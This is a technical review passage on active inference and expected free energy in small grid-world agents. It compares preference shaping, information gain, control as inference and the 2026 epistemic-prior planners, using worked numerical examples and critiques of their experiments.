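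| Extra reward | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 61% | 53% |
| Potential based on the shortest safe route | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away | 0% | 8% |

Agents with the last kind of bonus went in loops, as the bicycle agent had. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, because it often directed agents toward the lava instead of the gap. It also more than doubled the early deaths. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because the potential was negative everywhere except in final states, where it had to be zero. Stepping into the lava therefore earned an immediate bonus. Over a whole episode this bonus gave no advantage over reaching the goal, but an agent early in training had not yet learned that.

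Torresan and colleagues' soft preferences are based on Manhattan distance, which matches the length of the shortest route only because their grid has no walls. In a maze, the same preferences could draw an agent into a dead end. Goal shaping could lead the agent around the walls, but the designer would need to know a good route in advance.

### Preferences that agents learn or revise

Designers still often set graded preferences by hand. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), an agent meant to make a beam bend prefers higher levels of sensor signal. The natural logarithm of the preference rises by 1 with each level, so each level is about 2.7 times as probable under the preference distribution as the one below. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) instead applies a Boltzmann distribution to a measure of desirability that can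 change as the agent collects data.

An agent can also learn which intermediate states to prefer. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) uses *Z-learning*, a method from KL control, for this in a grid world. Z-learning uses experience to estimate how desirable each state is. A state is desirable if the goal is easy to reach from it, so the learned preferences can take walls into account without a map from the designer.

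*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that in effect learns goal shaping from examples. A neural network learns from only five demonstrations of a task, and from the simulated robot's own successes, to predict a desirable state for each future time step. Training penalises the robot for its *preference regret*, the difference between the reward it predicts for the desirable states and the reward it predicts for the states it expects to reach.

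Several routes may lead to the same goal, and a network that learned only one would have the same weakness as a hard, shaped preference. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the network predict a mixture of several desirable trajectories, and they reward variety among them. They report that their method outperformed other ways of learning from demonstrations.

Preferences can also follow an agent's changing needs. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that searches a 6 × 6 grid for food and water and dies if its hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen becomes too severe. In one version, its preference for food rises with its estimated hunger, and its preference for water with its estimated thirst. It was unclear whether this helped on the first 11 grid layouts, but on 72 further layouts the changing preferences increased average survival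 time by 8 per cent of an episode.

The changing preferences also affected what the agent learned about its own body. It kept its needs further from dangerous levels, so it experienced a narrower range of levels. Its model of its bodily signals was worse than a fixed-preference agent's when averaged over all possible levels, but slightly better for the levels it experienced. The shaped agents on the 3 × 3 grid may similarly have known their own path well, even though they learned less about the grid as a whole.

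## Preferences over observations and the value of information

The agents on the 3 × 3 grid always knew which cell they were in. When part of the state is hidden, an action can provide information as well as reward. Active inference counts this information in a plan's favor. It also usually defines preferences over observations instead of states, since observations are all that the agent receives. Either choice can change what the agent does.

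### Two readings of expected free energy

For a single future step, let Q(s) be the agent's prediction of the hidden state under a plan, and let P(o | s) be the probability of each observation in each state. Together they determine Q(o), the probability of each observation, and Q(s | o), what the agent would believe after seeing it. With preferences C(o) over observations, expected free energy is

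G = E_Q[log Q(s) − log C(o) − log Q(s | o)].

Grouping the two terms that contain s gives

G = −E_Q[log C(o)] − E_Q[KL(Q(s | o) || Q(s))].

This is the cross-entropy, which is low when the agent expects observations it prefers, minus the *information gain*, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The active inference literature calls the information gain "epistemic value". By Bayes' rule, Q(s | o) / Q(s) equals P(o | s) / Q(o), and making this substitution gives another reading of the same score:

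G = KL(Q(o) || C(o)) + E_Q[H[P(o | s)]].

The KL divergence is the *risk* term, now measured over observations. The remaining term is *ambiguity*, the expected uncertainty of an observation given the state that produces it.

In the earlier corridor example, a robot is equally likely to be in any of four corridors. Its camera always shows a door in two of them, and shows one half the time in the other two. Suppose the robot can also cover the lens and see only black, and that it has no preference among the three possible observations (door, no door and black), so each has a probability of 1/3 under C.

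| | Camera open | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Information gain | 0.216 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.536 | 1.099 |
| Ambiguity | 0.347 | 0 |
| G | 0.883 | 1.099 |

An agent can therefore avoid ambiguity without seeking information. The covered camera has no ambiguity because it shows black in every corridor, but the robot learns nothing from it. The robot keeps the lens open because varied observations lower the risk term by more than they raise the ambiguity term.

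If the agent can see the state, ambiguity is zero and G is the KL divergence that Da Costa and colleagues studied. The entropy of the future state then equals the information gain, because the agent learns the state on arrival. So the entropy bonus that made the matching agent gamble rewarded it for finding out whether the ticket had won.

*Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* lists a further component, *novelty*, the expected information gain about unknown parameters of the environment. Suppose an agent considers every success rate for a button, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Its first press has a novelty of 0.19 nats. After five successes and five failures, another press has a novelty of only 0.04 nats. Pressing a button that the agent knows works exactly half the time has no novelty, although the result is just as uncertain. In the bandit with one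 untested action, trying that action once would have a novelty of 0.69 nats.

### Reward as an observation

In tasks with a reward function, active inference agents commonly receive the reward as one more sensor reading, r, with a Boltzmann preference proportional to exp(βr). If they have no preferences among their other readings, minimising cross-entropy again means maximising expected reward. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe the same relation in reverse, with reward as the log probability of an observation. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, bring in rewards only to compare the two frameworks, since active inference normally just requires that the agent prefer some observations to others. (Their formula makes the logarithm of the preference proportional to exp(r),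 but the Boltzmann form has no logarithm there.)

A reward reading can also be informative, and how informative it is depends on how the designer models chance. In the lottery at β = 1, the cross-entropy is 3.07 for the safe action and 3.27 for the gamble. Two models with the same odds, rewards and preferences can still lead to different choices. If the hidden state includes "this ticket wins", the payout reveals 0.50 nats about that state, which lowers the gamble's score to 2.77, so the agent gambles. If the hidden state includes only "the agent holds a ticket", the payout is treated as a noisy reading. The 0.50 nats then count as ambiguity, the gamble's score stays at 3.27, and the agent takes the safe action.

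### A maze with a cue

Friston's group used a T-maze to demonstrate information seeking in 2015, and variants of it have since become a standard test. In the version in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022), the agent starts at a junction and can go to a left arm, a right arm or a cue. One arm holds a reward, but the agent does not know which. The cue shows where the reward is. If the agent enters an arm, it has to stay there. In *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023), the agent has two moves, and the correct arm gives a reward only with a certain probability.

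Suppose the correct arm pays with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. The observation of a reward is worth 2, the observation of no reward in an arm is worth −2, and everything else is worth 0. At β = 1, the agent scores its next move as follows:

| Next move | G before seeing the cue | G after the cue indicates left |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the junction | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Left arm | 1.89 | 0.65 |
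| Right arm | 1.89 | 3.85 |
| Cue | 1.56 | 2.25 |

At first every move has an expected reward of 0, so the agent chooses the move that provides the most information. The cue removes all uncertainty about the reward's location, a gain of 0.69 nats, while visiting an arm gives slightly unreliable evidence, a gain of 0.37 nats. The agent therefore visits the cue first and then goes left. In *Active Inference* (2026), even an agent that plans only one step ahead prefers the cue, purely for the one bit (0.69 nats) of information it provides. People also mostly visit the cue first, according to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024).

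The agent is cautious here because it values finding an empty arm at −2. If that value were 0, an agent scoring only its next move would enter an arm at random whenever β was above about 0.33. As *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* notes, information dominates the choice when the available actions offer little reward.

Van de Laar and colleagues contrast the information-seeking agent with a purely goal-directed one, which would go straight to an arm. This assumes that the goal-directed agent compares fixed plans. A fixed plan cannot depend on what the cue shows, so "cue, then left" has an expected reward of 0, the same as entering the left arm immediately. An agent that plans over its own future beliefs can foresee that it will know the correct arm after seeing the cue. It expects a reward of 1.6 from visiting the cue first and 0 from choosing an arm now, so it visits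 the cue even without a bonus for information.

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) compares two active inference agents, modelled as rats, in repeated trials of a T-maze. The one that planned over future beliefs consulted the cue confidently until it learned that the reward was always on the left. The other was less confident and partly inclined to stay in the centre, where it could avoid unpleasant outcomes. It also stopped consulting the cue a few trials earlier, because it underestimated how informative the cue was. In this maze, the underestimate happened to prevent some unnecessary visits to the cue.

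### A coin that does not matter

The cue is useful because it leads to a reward. To separate the value of information from its usefulness, suppose that a fair coin lies under a cover. Looking at it gives a reward of −0.5, and nothing else depends on which side is up. The agent observes "covered" if it leaves the coin alone, and "heads" or "tails" if it looks.

A designer who sets preferences directly over observations at β = 1 gives "covered" a weight of 1 and the other two observations a weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, each. These weights normalise to preferences of 0.452, 0.274 and 0.274. Looking raises the cross-entropy by 0.5 nats but gains 0.69 nats of information, so the agent looks.

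Another designer sets preferences over the four states, in which the coin is heads or tails and the agent has or has not looked. Each of the two states in which it has not looked gets a preference of 0.311, and each of the other two gets 0.189. The score is now the KL divergence over states plus ambiguity. Ambiguity is zero in every state, and the coin contributes the same 0.69 nats of entropy whether or not the agent looks. The scores of the two actions therefore differ only by the 0.5 penalty for looking, so the agent leaves the coin covered.

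The second designer could also derive observation preferences from these state preferences by adding the preferences of the states that produce each observation. "Covered" then gets 0.622, because two states produce it, and "heads" and "tails" get 0.189 each.

| Preferences | G if the agent leaves the coin | G if it looks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set directly over observations | 0.79 | 0.60 | Look |
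| Set over states | 0.47 | 0.97 | Leave it |
| Over observations, derived from states | 0.47 | 0.97 | Leave it |

Deriving the preferences removes the difference. The reversal therefore came from weighting "covered" as one outcome when it stands for two states, much as counting losing tickets by colour changed the matching agent's choice. The first designer's preferences imply that each state in which the agent has looked is more desirable (0.274) than each state in which it has not (0.226), which someone who penalised looking probably did not intend.

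A reward maximiser that plans over its future beliefs values an observation by how much it improves later decisions:

value of information = expected reward of the best action chosen after the observation − expected reward of the best action chosen now.

For the irrelevant coin this is zero, so the agent never looks, whatever the value of β. If it could win 2 by naming the side that is up, a guess would earn 1 on average, while looking first would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent would look. If it were already 90 per cent sure of heads, a guess would earn 1.8 on average, so it would guess without looking.

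Information gain does not depend on these stakes. Learning how a fair coin landed gives 0.69 nats whether the prize is nothing, 2 or a million. At low β an active inference agent may therefore give up reward to learn useless facts, and an agent that compares fixed plans may give up too little to learn valuable ones. However, the bonus is much easier to compute than a plan over all possible future beliefs.

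### Goals as likelihoods and goals as priors

Control as inference, in its usual form, has no bonus for gaining information. Millidge, Seth and colleagues attribute this difference from active inference to where each framework encodes the goal. Levine's optimality variable adds a *likelihood*, the probability exp(r) of "success" in a given state, to an otherwise accurate model of the world. Active inference instead changes a *prior*, replacing the probability of each observation with the agent's preference for it.

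The effect appears in the free energy of a plan, which contains log Q(s) minus the logarithm of the model. When the goal is in the prior, the model is C(o) × Q(s | o), so the free energy includes log Q(s) − log Q(s | o), whose average is the negative of the information gain. When the goal is in the likelihood, the model contains the predicted state distribution Q(s), so the two copies of log Q(s) cancel, leaving no reward for learning about the state. Millidge and colleagues confirm this by constructing a version of active inference with preferences in the likelihood and showing that it has the same objective as the control-as-inference approach in an MDP.

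They also rule out the possibility that the information gain comes from using fixed plans instead of policies. Control as inference usually looks for policies and active inference for fixed plans, but they derive both versions of both frameworks. Moving from plans to policies adds an action-entropy term to each framework, while only active inference has an information gain term, which appears in both of its versions.

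Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference supports only random exploration, while active inference directs exploration towards what the agent does not know. At β = 1, an agent following the soft policy from control as inference would look at the irrelevant coin 38 per cent of the time, and just as often if the cover hid a blank card. In a partially observed problem, the framework also penalises ambiguity, but neither the covered nor the uncovered coin is ambiguous, so the penalty would not change that percentage. The conclusion applies to objectives that score each time step separately, not to methods that carry the agent's beliefs forward, such as the one for the drifting bandit.

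*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) argues that people have made too much of the binary optimality variable, which is only a general way of turning a cost into a log likelihood. When the cost measures distance from a target, it is more natural to treat the target as a measurement that the agent pretends to have made. For example, a thermostat controller might have real past readings of 17 and 18 degrees and imaginary readings of 21 degrees for every future step. A single inference procedure then estimates the current temperature from the real readings and finds the heating actions that best explain the imaginary ones. The assumed sensor noise describes the thermometer's error for past steps and the strength of the preference for future steps, where a smaller value means a stronger preference.

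Imohiosen and colleagues argue that when the real and imaginary measurements are of the same kind, as they are here, active inference is control as inference under partial observation, with the cost defined on observations. In a simulated linear system with Gaussian noise, their method estimated the state for 50 steps, then switched to control and reproduced the standard optimal controller.

Their unification leaves out information gain, though. It fixes future observations at their desired values, whereas expected free energy averages over the observations the agent might actually receive and accounts for how each would change its beliefs. Their example could not show this difference because, in a linear Gaussian system with constant sensor noise, the agent learns the same amount wherever it goes, so information gain is the same for every plan.

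*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) compares two agents with the same objective in a continuous T-maze. The agent that assumed constant observation noise ignored the cue, went to the arm its initial beliefs favored and stayed there. The agent that modeled noise as dependent on its position read the cue and crossed to the other arm. An information bonus can therefore direct exploration only if the agent's model represents some places as more informative than others.

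### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference have often presented the information gain as a consequence of a deeper theory, the *free energy principle*. According to this principle, living things keep their average surprise low by minimising variational free energy. Supporters usually argue that such an agent must also expect to minimise free energy in the future, and should therefore choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

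Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that expected free energy is not the variational free energy of a future moment. Variational free energy compares the model with the agent's beliefs *after* an observation. Keeping that definition and averaging over possible observations gives what they call the *free energy of the future*,

E_Q[log Q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)],

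where p̃ is a model that includes the agent's goals. Expected free energy has the belief *before* the observation, Q(s), in place of Q(s | o). That replacement subtracts exactly one information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is there by construction and does not follow from free energy minimisation.

They go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. In perception, variational free energy contains a complexity penalty that stops beliefs from moving too far from the prior in response to one noisy observation. In planning, the same penalty would make an agent avoid observations that might change its beliefs. *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* (Ortega and Braun, 2015) had already pointed out that one can interpret information terms as a penalty for processing information instead of a bonus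 for acquiring it.

However, the penalty depends on where the goals are placed. It appears if p̃ is C(o) × Q(s), with the goals in the likelihood. If p̃ is C(o) × Q(s | o), the form that leads to expected free energy, the terms in Q(s | o) cancel and the free energy of the future is just the cross-entropy. An agent that minimises it maximises expected reward and is indifferent to information. The main objection stands because the variational free energy gives the agent no reason to explore in either case.

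Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence from the agent's unbiased predictions about states and observations to its goal-directed model. It contains the same information gain term as expected free energy. It also reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can use one objective for perception and planning.

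The coin example shows how these objectives differ when the preferences are set directly over observations. In the last column, the cover hides a screen that flashes black or white at random and is unrelated to any hidden state. Looking at the screen also carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Objective | Leave the cover on | Look at the coin | Look at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future, goals in the prior | 0.79 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
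| Free energy of the future, goals in the likelihood | 0.79 | 1.99 | 1.29 |
| Expected free energy | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Expected free energy is the only one of the four that prefers learning about the coin to watching noise. The proposed replacement favours both equally. When p̃ is C(o) × Q(s | o), the replacement equals the risk term alone, so it has no ambiguity term to offset the value it gives to random observations. Millidge and colleagues describe this as an additional exploratory drive. In the lottery, the replacement would make the agent gamble at β = 1 even if the designer modelled the payout as noise.

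The table also illustrates their argument about bounds. The average surprise of future observations is the cross-entropy, which is 1.29 for looking at the coin. The free energy of the future is never below the cross-entropy, so lowering it limits the agent's surprise. Expected free energy is normally below the cross-entropy, and lowering it further by seeking information can move it away from surprise, the quantity that the free energy principle is about.

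In one of several replies, Friston and co-authors returned to the question in 2023 and used an argument from physics to identify a class of systems for which the definitions of expected free energy agree. These systems have almost no random fluctuations, so observations reveal the state and ambiguity disappears. In applications, they keep the ambiguity term so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. But the information term matters most when much of the state is hidden, and the derivation works less well there.

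Van de Laar and colleagues add a constraint to the free energy that encodes the assumption that the agent will make definite observations in the future, and they obtain information-seeking behaviour through message passing. In their 2026 derivation, Nuijten and colleagues instead add "epistemic priors" to the model. Both methods produce exploration within variational inference, but both require an addition to the plain variational free energy, which is consistent with the original objection.

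Millidge and colleagues suspect that ideal exploration would require an agent to model how several time steps connect and how it will learn along the way. A reward maximiser that plans over its future beliefs does both, so it needs no separate term for information. Millidge and colleagues do not claim, however, that agents should stop using expected free energy.

### Conflicting definitions of the score

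The literature also lacks a single definition of expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine four common formulas and try to derive them all from one. Risk over observations plus ambiguity always equals cross-entropy minus information gain. Risk over states plus ambiguity equals the fourth formula, which subtracts the entropy of future states from an expected "energy".

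The formulas based on states never give a lower score than those based on observations, provided the observation preferences are derived from the state preferences. The gap is

E_Q[KL(Q(s | o) || C(s | o))],

the average distance between what the agent would believe after an observation and what its preferences imply about the state behind that observation. In the coin example the gap was zero because both treat heads and tails as equally likely under the cover.

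Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of score lead to different behaviour once the preferences are compatible. A simple case shows that they can. Suppose two rooms look exactly alike, and an agent's preference distribution gives the left one probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1. The risk over states is 0.11 for going left and 2.30 for going right. But the observations are the same in either room, so the risk over observations is zero for both and gives the agent no reason to go left.

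Neither definition is fully satisfactory. The one based on states can be justified by starting from an agent that aims to bring about its preferred states, but it does not lead back to the information-gain formula, which is the one that explains exploration. The definition based on observations leads to all four formulas, two of them as upper bounds, but Champion and colleagues find no derivation of it from first principles.

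There may also be no preferences over states that are compatible with the chosen preferences over observations. Suppose there are two states and a sensor that identifies the current one correctly 60 per cent of the time. A designer wants the first reading with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Solving for the state preferences that would produce these numbers gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. An agent that was always in the first state would get the first reading 60 per cent of the time, and an agent that was always in the second state would get it 40 per cent of the time, so preferences over states can only produce a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for that reading.

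An agent can plan well with preferences over only states or only observations. Problems arise when a designer wants preferences over both, or assumes that results for one kind carry over to the other. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states mathematically safer, because they always imply valid preferences over observations. But preferences over observations are often easier to use in practice, because a neural network may learn hidden states that the designer cannot interpret.

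Champion and colleagues also argue that preferences should not be part of the agent's model of the world. Some earlier papers use the same symbol, P(o), for both the probability that the agent will see something and how much it wants to see it. Parr and Friston compare an agent that acts on such a model to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm existing beliefs.

An agent's goal can disappear if its goal-directed model must also match its ordinary beliefs about how observations relate to states. Suppose an agent with a barometer expects rain with probability 0.7 but wants sunshine with probability 0.9. If its goal-directed model uses the true probabilities of each barometer reading in each kind of weather, and also infers the weather correctly from each reading, then by Bayes' rule it must also give rain a probability of 0.7. Champion and colleagues prove that, in general,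 these two requirements make the preferences over states identical to the agent's ordinary prior beliefs.

They avoid this by using a *forecast* distribution for what the agent expects and a *target* distribution for what it wants. Millidge, Seth and colleagues had described biased perception as characteristic of active inference, in contrast to the accurate world model of control as inference. With a separate target, an active inference agent can also keep an accurate model and still receive credit for gaining information.

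## Planners that seek information: tests in three grid worlds

Two 2026 papers from a group at Eindhoven University of Technology show how to change an ordinary variational inference problem so it includes expected free energy. One adds factors to the agent's model. The other rewrites these factors as entropy terms, derives a message-passing planner from them, and tests it in three small grid worlds where the agent does not know the layout or contents in advance.

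### Epistemic priors

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues start from a model P of future states s, observations o and actions a. The model also has an unknown parameter θ that stays fixed during an episode, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward. They multiply the model by a preference distribution over states, and then by three further factors called *epistemic priors*:

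- Each plan gets a weight of exp(entropy of the future states it leads to).
- Each sequence of states gets a weight of exp(−ambiguity), so states with predictable observations count for more.
- Each combination of states and observations gets a weight of exp(information gain about θ).

Apart from a constant, the variational free energy of the enlarged model is

E_Q[G(plan)] + KL(Q || P).

G is the expected free energy, here risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. The KL divergence, the *complexity* term, measures how far the agent's predictions depart from the original model. If the predictions follow that model exactly, only the choice of plan can add complexity. The best distribution then gives each plan a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−G), much as in standard active inference.

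In the lottery at β = 1, the first epistemic prior gives the gamble a weight of exp(0.50), or 1.65, and the safe action a weight of 1. With the true odds, this raises the probability of gambling from 0.45 to 0.57. The name "epistemic" is therefore slightly misleading, because the prior favours any action with an unpredictable result, even if the agent learns nothing useful from it.

These factors are also unusual priors because they depend on Q, the distribution that the inference solves for. Nuijten and colleagues chose them so that expected free energy would appear in the result.

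### Mazes with a cue

The paper compares this objective with plain free energy, free energy with the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and two existing active inference planners. In the T-maze, a cue shows which arm holds the reward.

The main test is the *Reactivity Maze*, which adds a cue to the earlier problem with a dial. Five positions form a ring, and either of two could be the goal. As before, the agent has full control only with the dial at its highest setting, but at lower settings it may now fall into a safe state that it cannot leave. Ending at the goal with the dial at its highest setting gives 1, ending at a wrong position gives −1, and the safe state gives 0.33. The cue identifies the goal but then moves the agent to a random position, so the agent cannot choose its last move in advance.

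In the third environment, *DoorKey*, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, but sees only the nine cells around it.

| Method | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | Reactivity Maze reward | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Standard active inference (fixed plans) | 100% | 61% | 0.56 | Not tested |
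| Free energy with planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Plain free energy | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 4% |

In the Reactivity Maze, the standard planner visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes, because no fixed plan can use what the cue shows. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this explanation by keeping the epistemic priors but preventing future actions from depending on future states. The restricted agent could not reliably use the information to succeed, so an agent in this maze needs both a reason to seek information and a way to plan its response to what it learns.

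DoorKey provides no evidence for the epistemic priors. The agent sees the key and door while moving around, and the method without these priors succeeded just as often and finished about three steps sooner. The existing active inference software could not run this environment because it has to list every state and observation.

Inference can also look finished before the agent has learned to seek information. In the T-maze, the free energy had almost levelled off after 500 rounds of optimisation, but the agent needed about 1,500 to succeed every time, and it did so at only one of the learning rates tried. In the Reactivity Maze, 100 rounds were enough, and every learning rate worked.

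### The priors as entropy corrections

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues remove the circular priors by working out what each contributes to the free energy. The contributions are all conditional entropies, so the free energy of the enlarged model equals the free energy of the preference-weighted model plus, at each time step,

2H[o | s, θ] − H[o | s] − H[s′ | s, a],

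where s′ is the next state. The last term comes from the prior on plans. The first two equal ambiguity minus novelty, because novelty is H[o | s] − H[o | s, θ], the uncertainty about an observation that knowing θ would remove. H[o | s, θ] appears twice because it is the ambiguity itself and also part of the novelty.

Suppose a sensor reports which of two equally likely conditions holds, and shows a blank if the agent does not use it. A perfect reading has no ambiguity and a novelty of 0.69 nats, so it lowers the score by 0.69. A reading that is right 75 per cent of the time has an ambiguity of 0.56 and a novelty of 0.13, so it raises the score by 0.43. An agent with this objective would choose the blank over the noisy reading, even though the reading contains some information.

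Even with these corrections, inference does not choose a policy properly, because the free energy still rewards random actions, as it does in marginal inference. Inference also needs the planning correction from value belief propagation, which cancels that reward by adding H[a | s].

| Objective | Terms added to the free energy at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | None |
| Cross-entropy planning | H[a \| s] |
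| Risk-minimising planning | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] |
| Full expected free energy planning | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] + 2H[o \| s, θ] − H[o \| s] |

Nuijten and colleagues argue that proper planning needs both the planning correction and the epistemic corrections. The argument is sound as a statement about the objectives, but the experiments do not test it. The only method in the three grid worlds without the planning correction is plain belief propagation, which also lacks the epistemic corrections. The agent in the earlier mazes had the epistemic priors without the planning correction, and it did at least as well as every other method there.

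### When cross-entropy planning maximises expected reward

The paper describes cross-entropy planning as equivalent to maximising expected reward. Its appendix bases this on the exact relation between cross-entropy and expected reward. But the planner's objective also contains the penalty for distorted transitions from planning inference. With equal prior probabilities for all actions, the objective is

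cross-entropy + KL(Q's transitions || true transitions),

apart from a constant. In the lottery at λ = 1, the safe action scores 3.07. The gamble scores 3.27 with the true odds but only 1.61 if Q can exaggerate the chance of winning, so the planner gambles.

Cross-entropy planning is therefore the same as expected reward maximisation only if Q must keep the true transitions, or in the limit as λ approaches zero. The appendix mentions that "the dynamics and entropy terms" remain in the objective, but states neither condition.

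The difference disappears in a deterministic environment such as RockSample. In Frozen Lake, a tenth of all moves slip. At λ = 1, assuming that a move will not slip adds only 0.11 nats to the objective, however bad the result of a slip, so the cross-entropy planner in that test is not quite a reward maximiser.

### The message-passing algorithm

Belief propagation works with local beliefs about a few variables at a time. The new entropy terms do not fit this form directly, because a conditional distribution is a ratio of two such beliefs. Nuijten and colleagues solve this by adding auxiliary conditional distributions, which they call *channels*. For example, the entropy H[o | s] is the lowest average of −log r(o | s) that any channel r can give, and r gives this minimum when it equals the agent's own conditional distribution Q(o | s).

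Each time step has four channels, which change two factors of the model. The observation factor becomes

P(o | s, θ) × r(o | s, θ)² / r(o | s),

and the transition factor becomes

P(s′ | s, a, θ) × r(a | s) / r(s′ | s, a).

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with uniform channels.
2. Pass messages forwards and backwards through time, as in ordinary belief propagation but with the changed factors.
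3. Combine each factor with its incoming messages to get local beliefs.
4. Move each channel towards the matching conditional distribution in those beliefs.
5. Recompute the factors and repeat from step 2 until the channels settle.
6. Take the most probable first action, observe the result, update the belief about θ, and plan again.

With all four channels, the algorithm carries out full planning. With only r(a | s), it becomes value belief propagation.

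During planning, imagined observations do not change the belief about θ. This keeps the calculation local, but the planner scores every future observation as if it were the first. It would assign a total of 1.39 nats to two perfect readings of the same object, although the second would add no information. Replanning after each real observation limits this overcounting.

The algorithm may also fail to converge. Some entropies in the objective have a plus sign and others a minus sign, so the best channels minimise it in some directions and maximise it in others, a case that the usual convergence results for belief propagation do not cover. Step 4 therefore uses *damping*, which sets each channel to a weighted geometric average of its old and new values. Nuijten and colleagues tried six weights and chose one for each method and world. With the best weights, the full planner converged in every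 trial run. With the most cautious weight, it converged within 1,000 rounds in only 20 per cent of the Frozen Lake trial runs.

### Three grid worlds

The three worlds are versions of standard test problems, and the unknown parameter θ describes their layout or contents. Nuijten and colleagues tested full planning, its simpler versions, and an earlier method of their own, which recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of belief propagation and leaves out the prior for novelty. They ran each method for 1,000 episodes in each world.

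| Method | Frozen Lake success | RockSample reward | Wumpus World success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Value belief propagation | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In *Frozen Lake*, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes. It has a noisy "hole or safe" sensor for every cell, and the noise increases with distance. A scan takes one step and has a low prior probability, but it makes all the sensors almost perfect for the rest of the episode.

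The ambiguity term is enough to make the agent scan because a scan improves the sensors for all remaining steps. A sensor that is wrong one time in five has an ambiguity of 0.50 nats, while one that is wrong one time in a thousand has 0.008. A scan would therefore reduce ambiguity by about half a nat for each of the 16 sensors at every remaining step. The agent learns where the holes are as a side effect of preferring clear readings. The ambiguity term would favour a scan just as strongly if the scan made every sensor permanently read "safe".

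In *RockSample*, a 4 × 4 grid contains three rocks at known positions, each equally likely to be good or bad. Collecting a good rock gives a reward of 2, collecting a bad one gives −3, and leaving the grid gives 1. The agent can check one rock at a time. A check is always right if the agent is standing on the rock, and right 75 per cent of the time from two cells away. It affects only one reading and leaves later observations as noisy as before, so its benefit is the information it gives about θ, which is novelty.

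Collecting an unchecked rock has an expected reward of −0.5, so the methods without novelty went straight to the exit. The full planner collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks. An agent that knew every rock's quality in advance would earn 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average, so the full planner did about as well as any planner could.

This result also depends on treating rock quality as a parameter. If the designer included it in the hidden state instead and kept the preferences over states, the objective would contain no novelty term for it. Only the ambiguity term could then favour checking the rocks, and the agent might ignore them, just as the agent with preferences over states left the irrelevant coin covered.

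*Wumpus World* is a 5 × 5 grid with four pits, a monster called the wumpus, and gold. The agent notices a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the wumpus and a glitter on the gold, but these signals are noisy and the agent is unsure of its position. A scan makes the three signals more accurate for one step. Even a clear breeze shows only that some neighbouring cell has a pit, so the agent has to combine readings from several places. As in RockSample, a scan is useful mainly for what it reveals about the layout.

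Missing novelty may not fully explain the earlier method's failure in this world. In both sample episodes shown in the paper, that method scanned but then stayed near the start or walked into a pit. It also uses a different algorithm from the full planner, and no test adds novelty to the earlier method or removes only novelty from the full planner. The results therefore do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

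The comparison with risk-minimising planning is uncertain for another reason. In the Wumpus World convergence runs, that method converged in at most 40 per cent of cases at any damping weight. Its 24.0 per cent success rate may therefore be partly due to the algorithm often failing to minimise its objective.

### A missing competitor

Nuijten and colleagues adapted these worlds to reward information gathering, so the large gaps do not show how often such planning would help elsewhere. The agent also starts with a complete list of possible layouts. In Frozen Lake, two holes can be arranged among 14 cells in 91 ways, but the agent has to distinguish only 15.

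The most important omission from these tests is a planner that maximises reward over its own future beliefs. The policies tested choose an action based on the agent's state, which in RockSample is just its position. Such a policy cannot represent "collect the rock if the check was good", so the check appears worthless without a novelty bonus.

A planner that takes its future beliefs into account would instead expect to gain 0.5 × 2 = 1 from checking the rock it stands on and collecting it only if it is good. It would therefore check each rock for the reward alone and could earn the same average of 4. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test an algorithm of this kind. In the Reactivity Maze, such a planner would also visit the cue, because knowing the goal raises its expected reward from 0.33 to 1.

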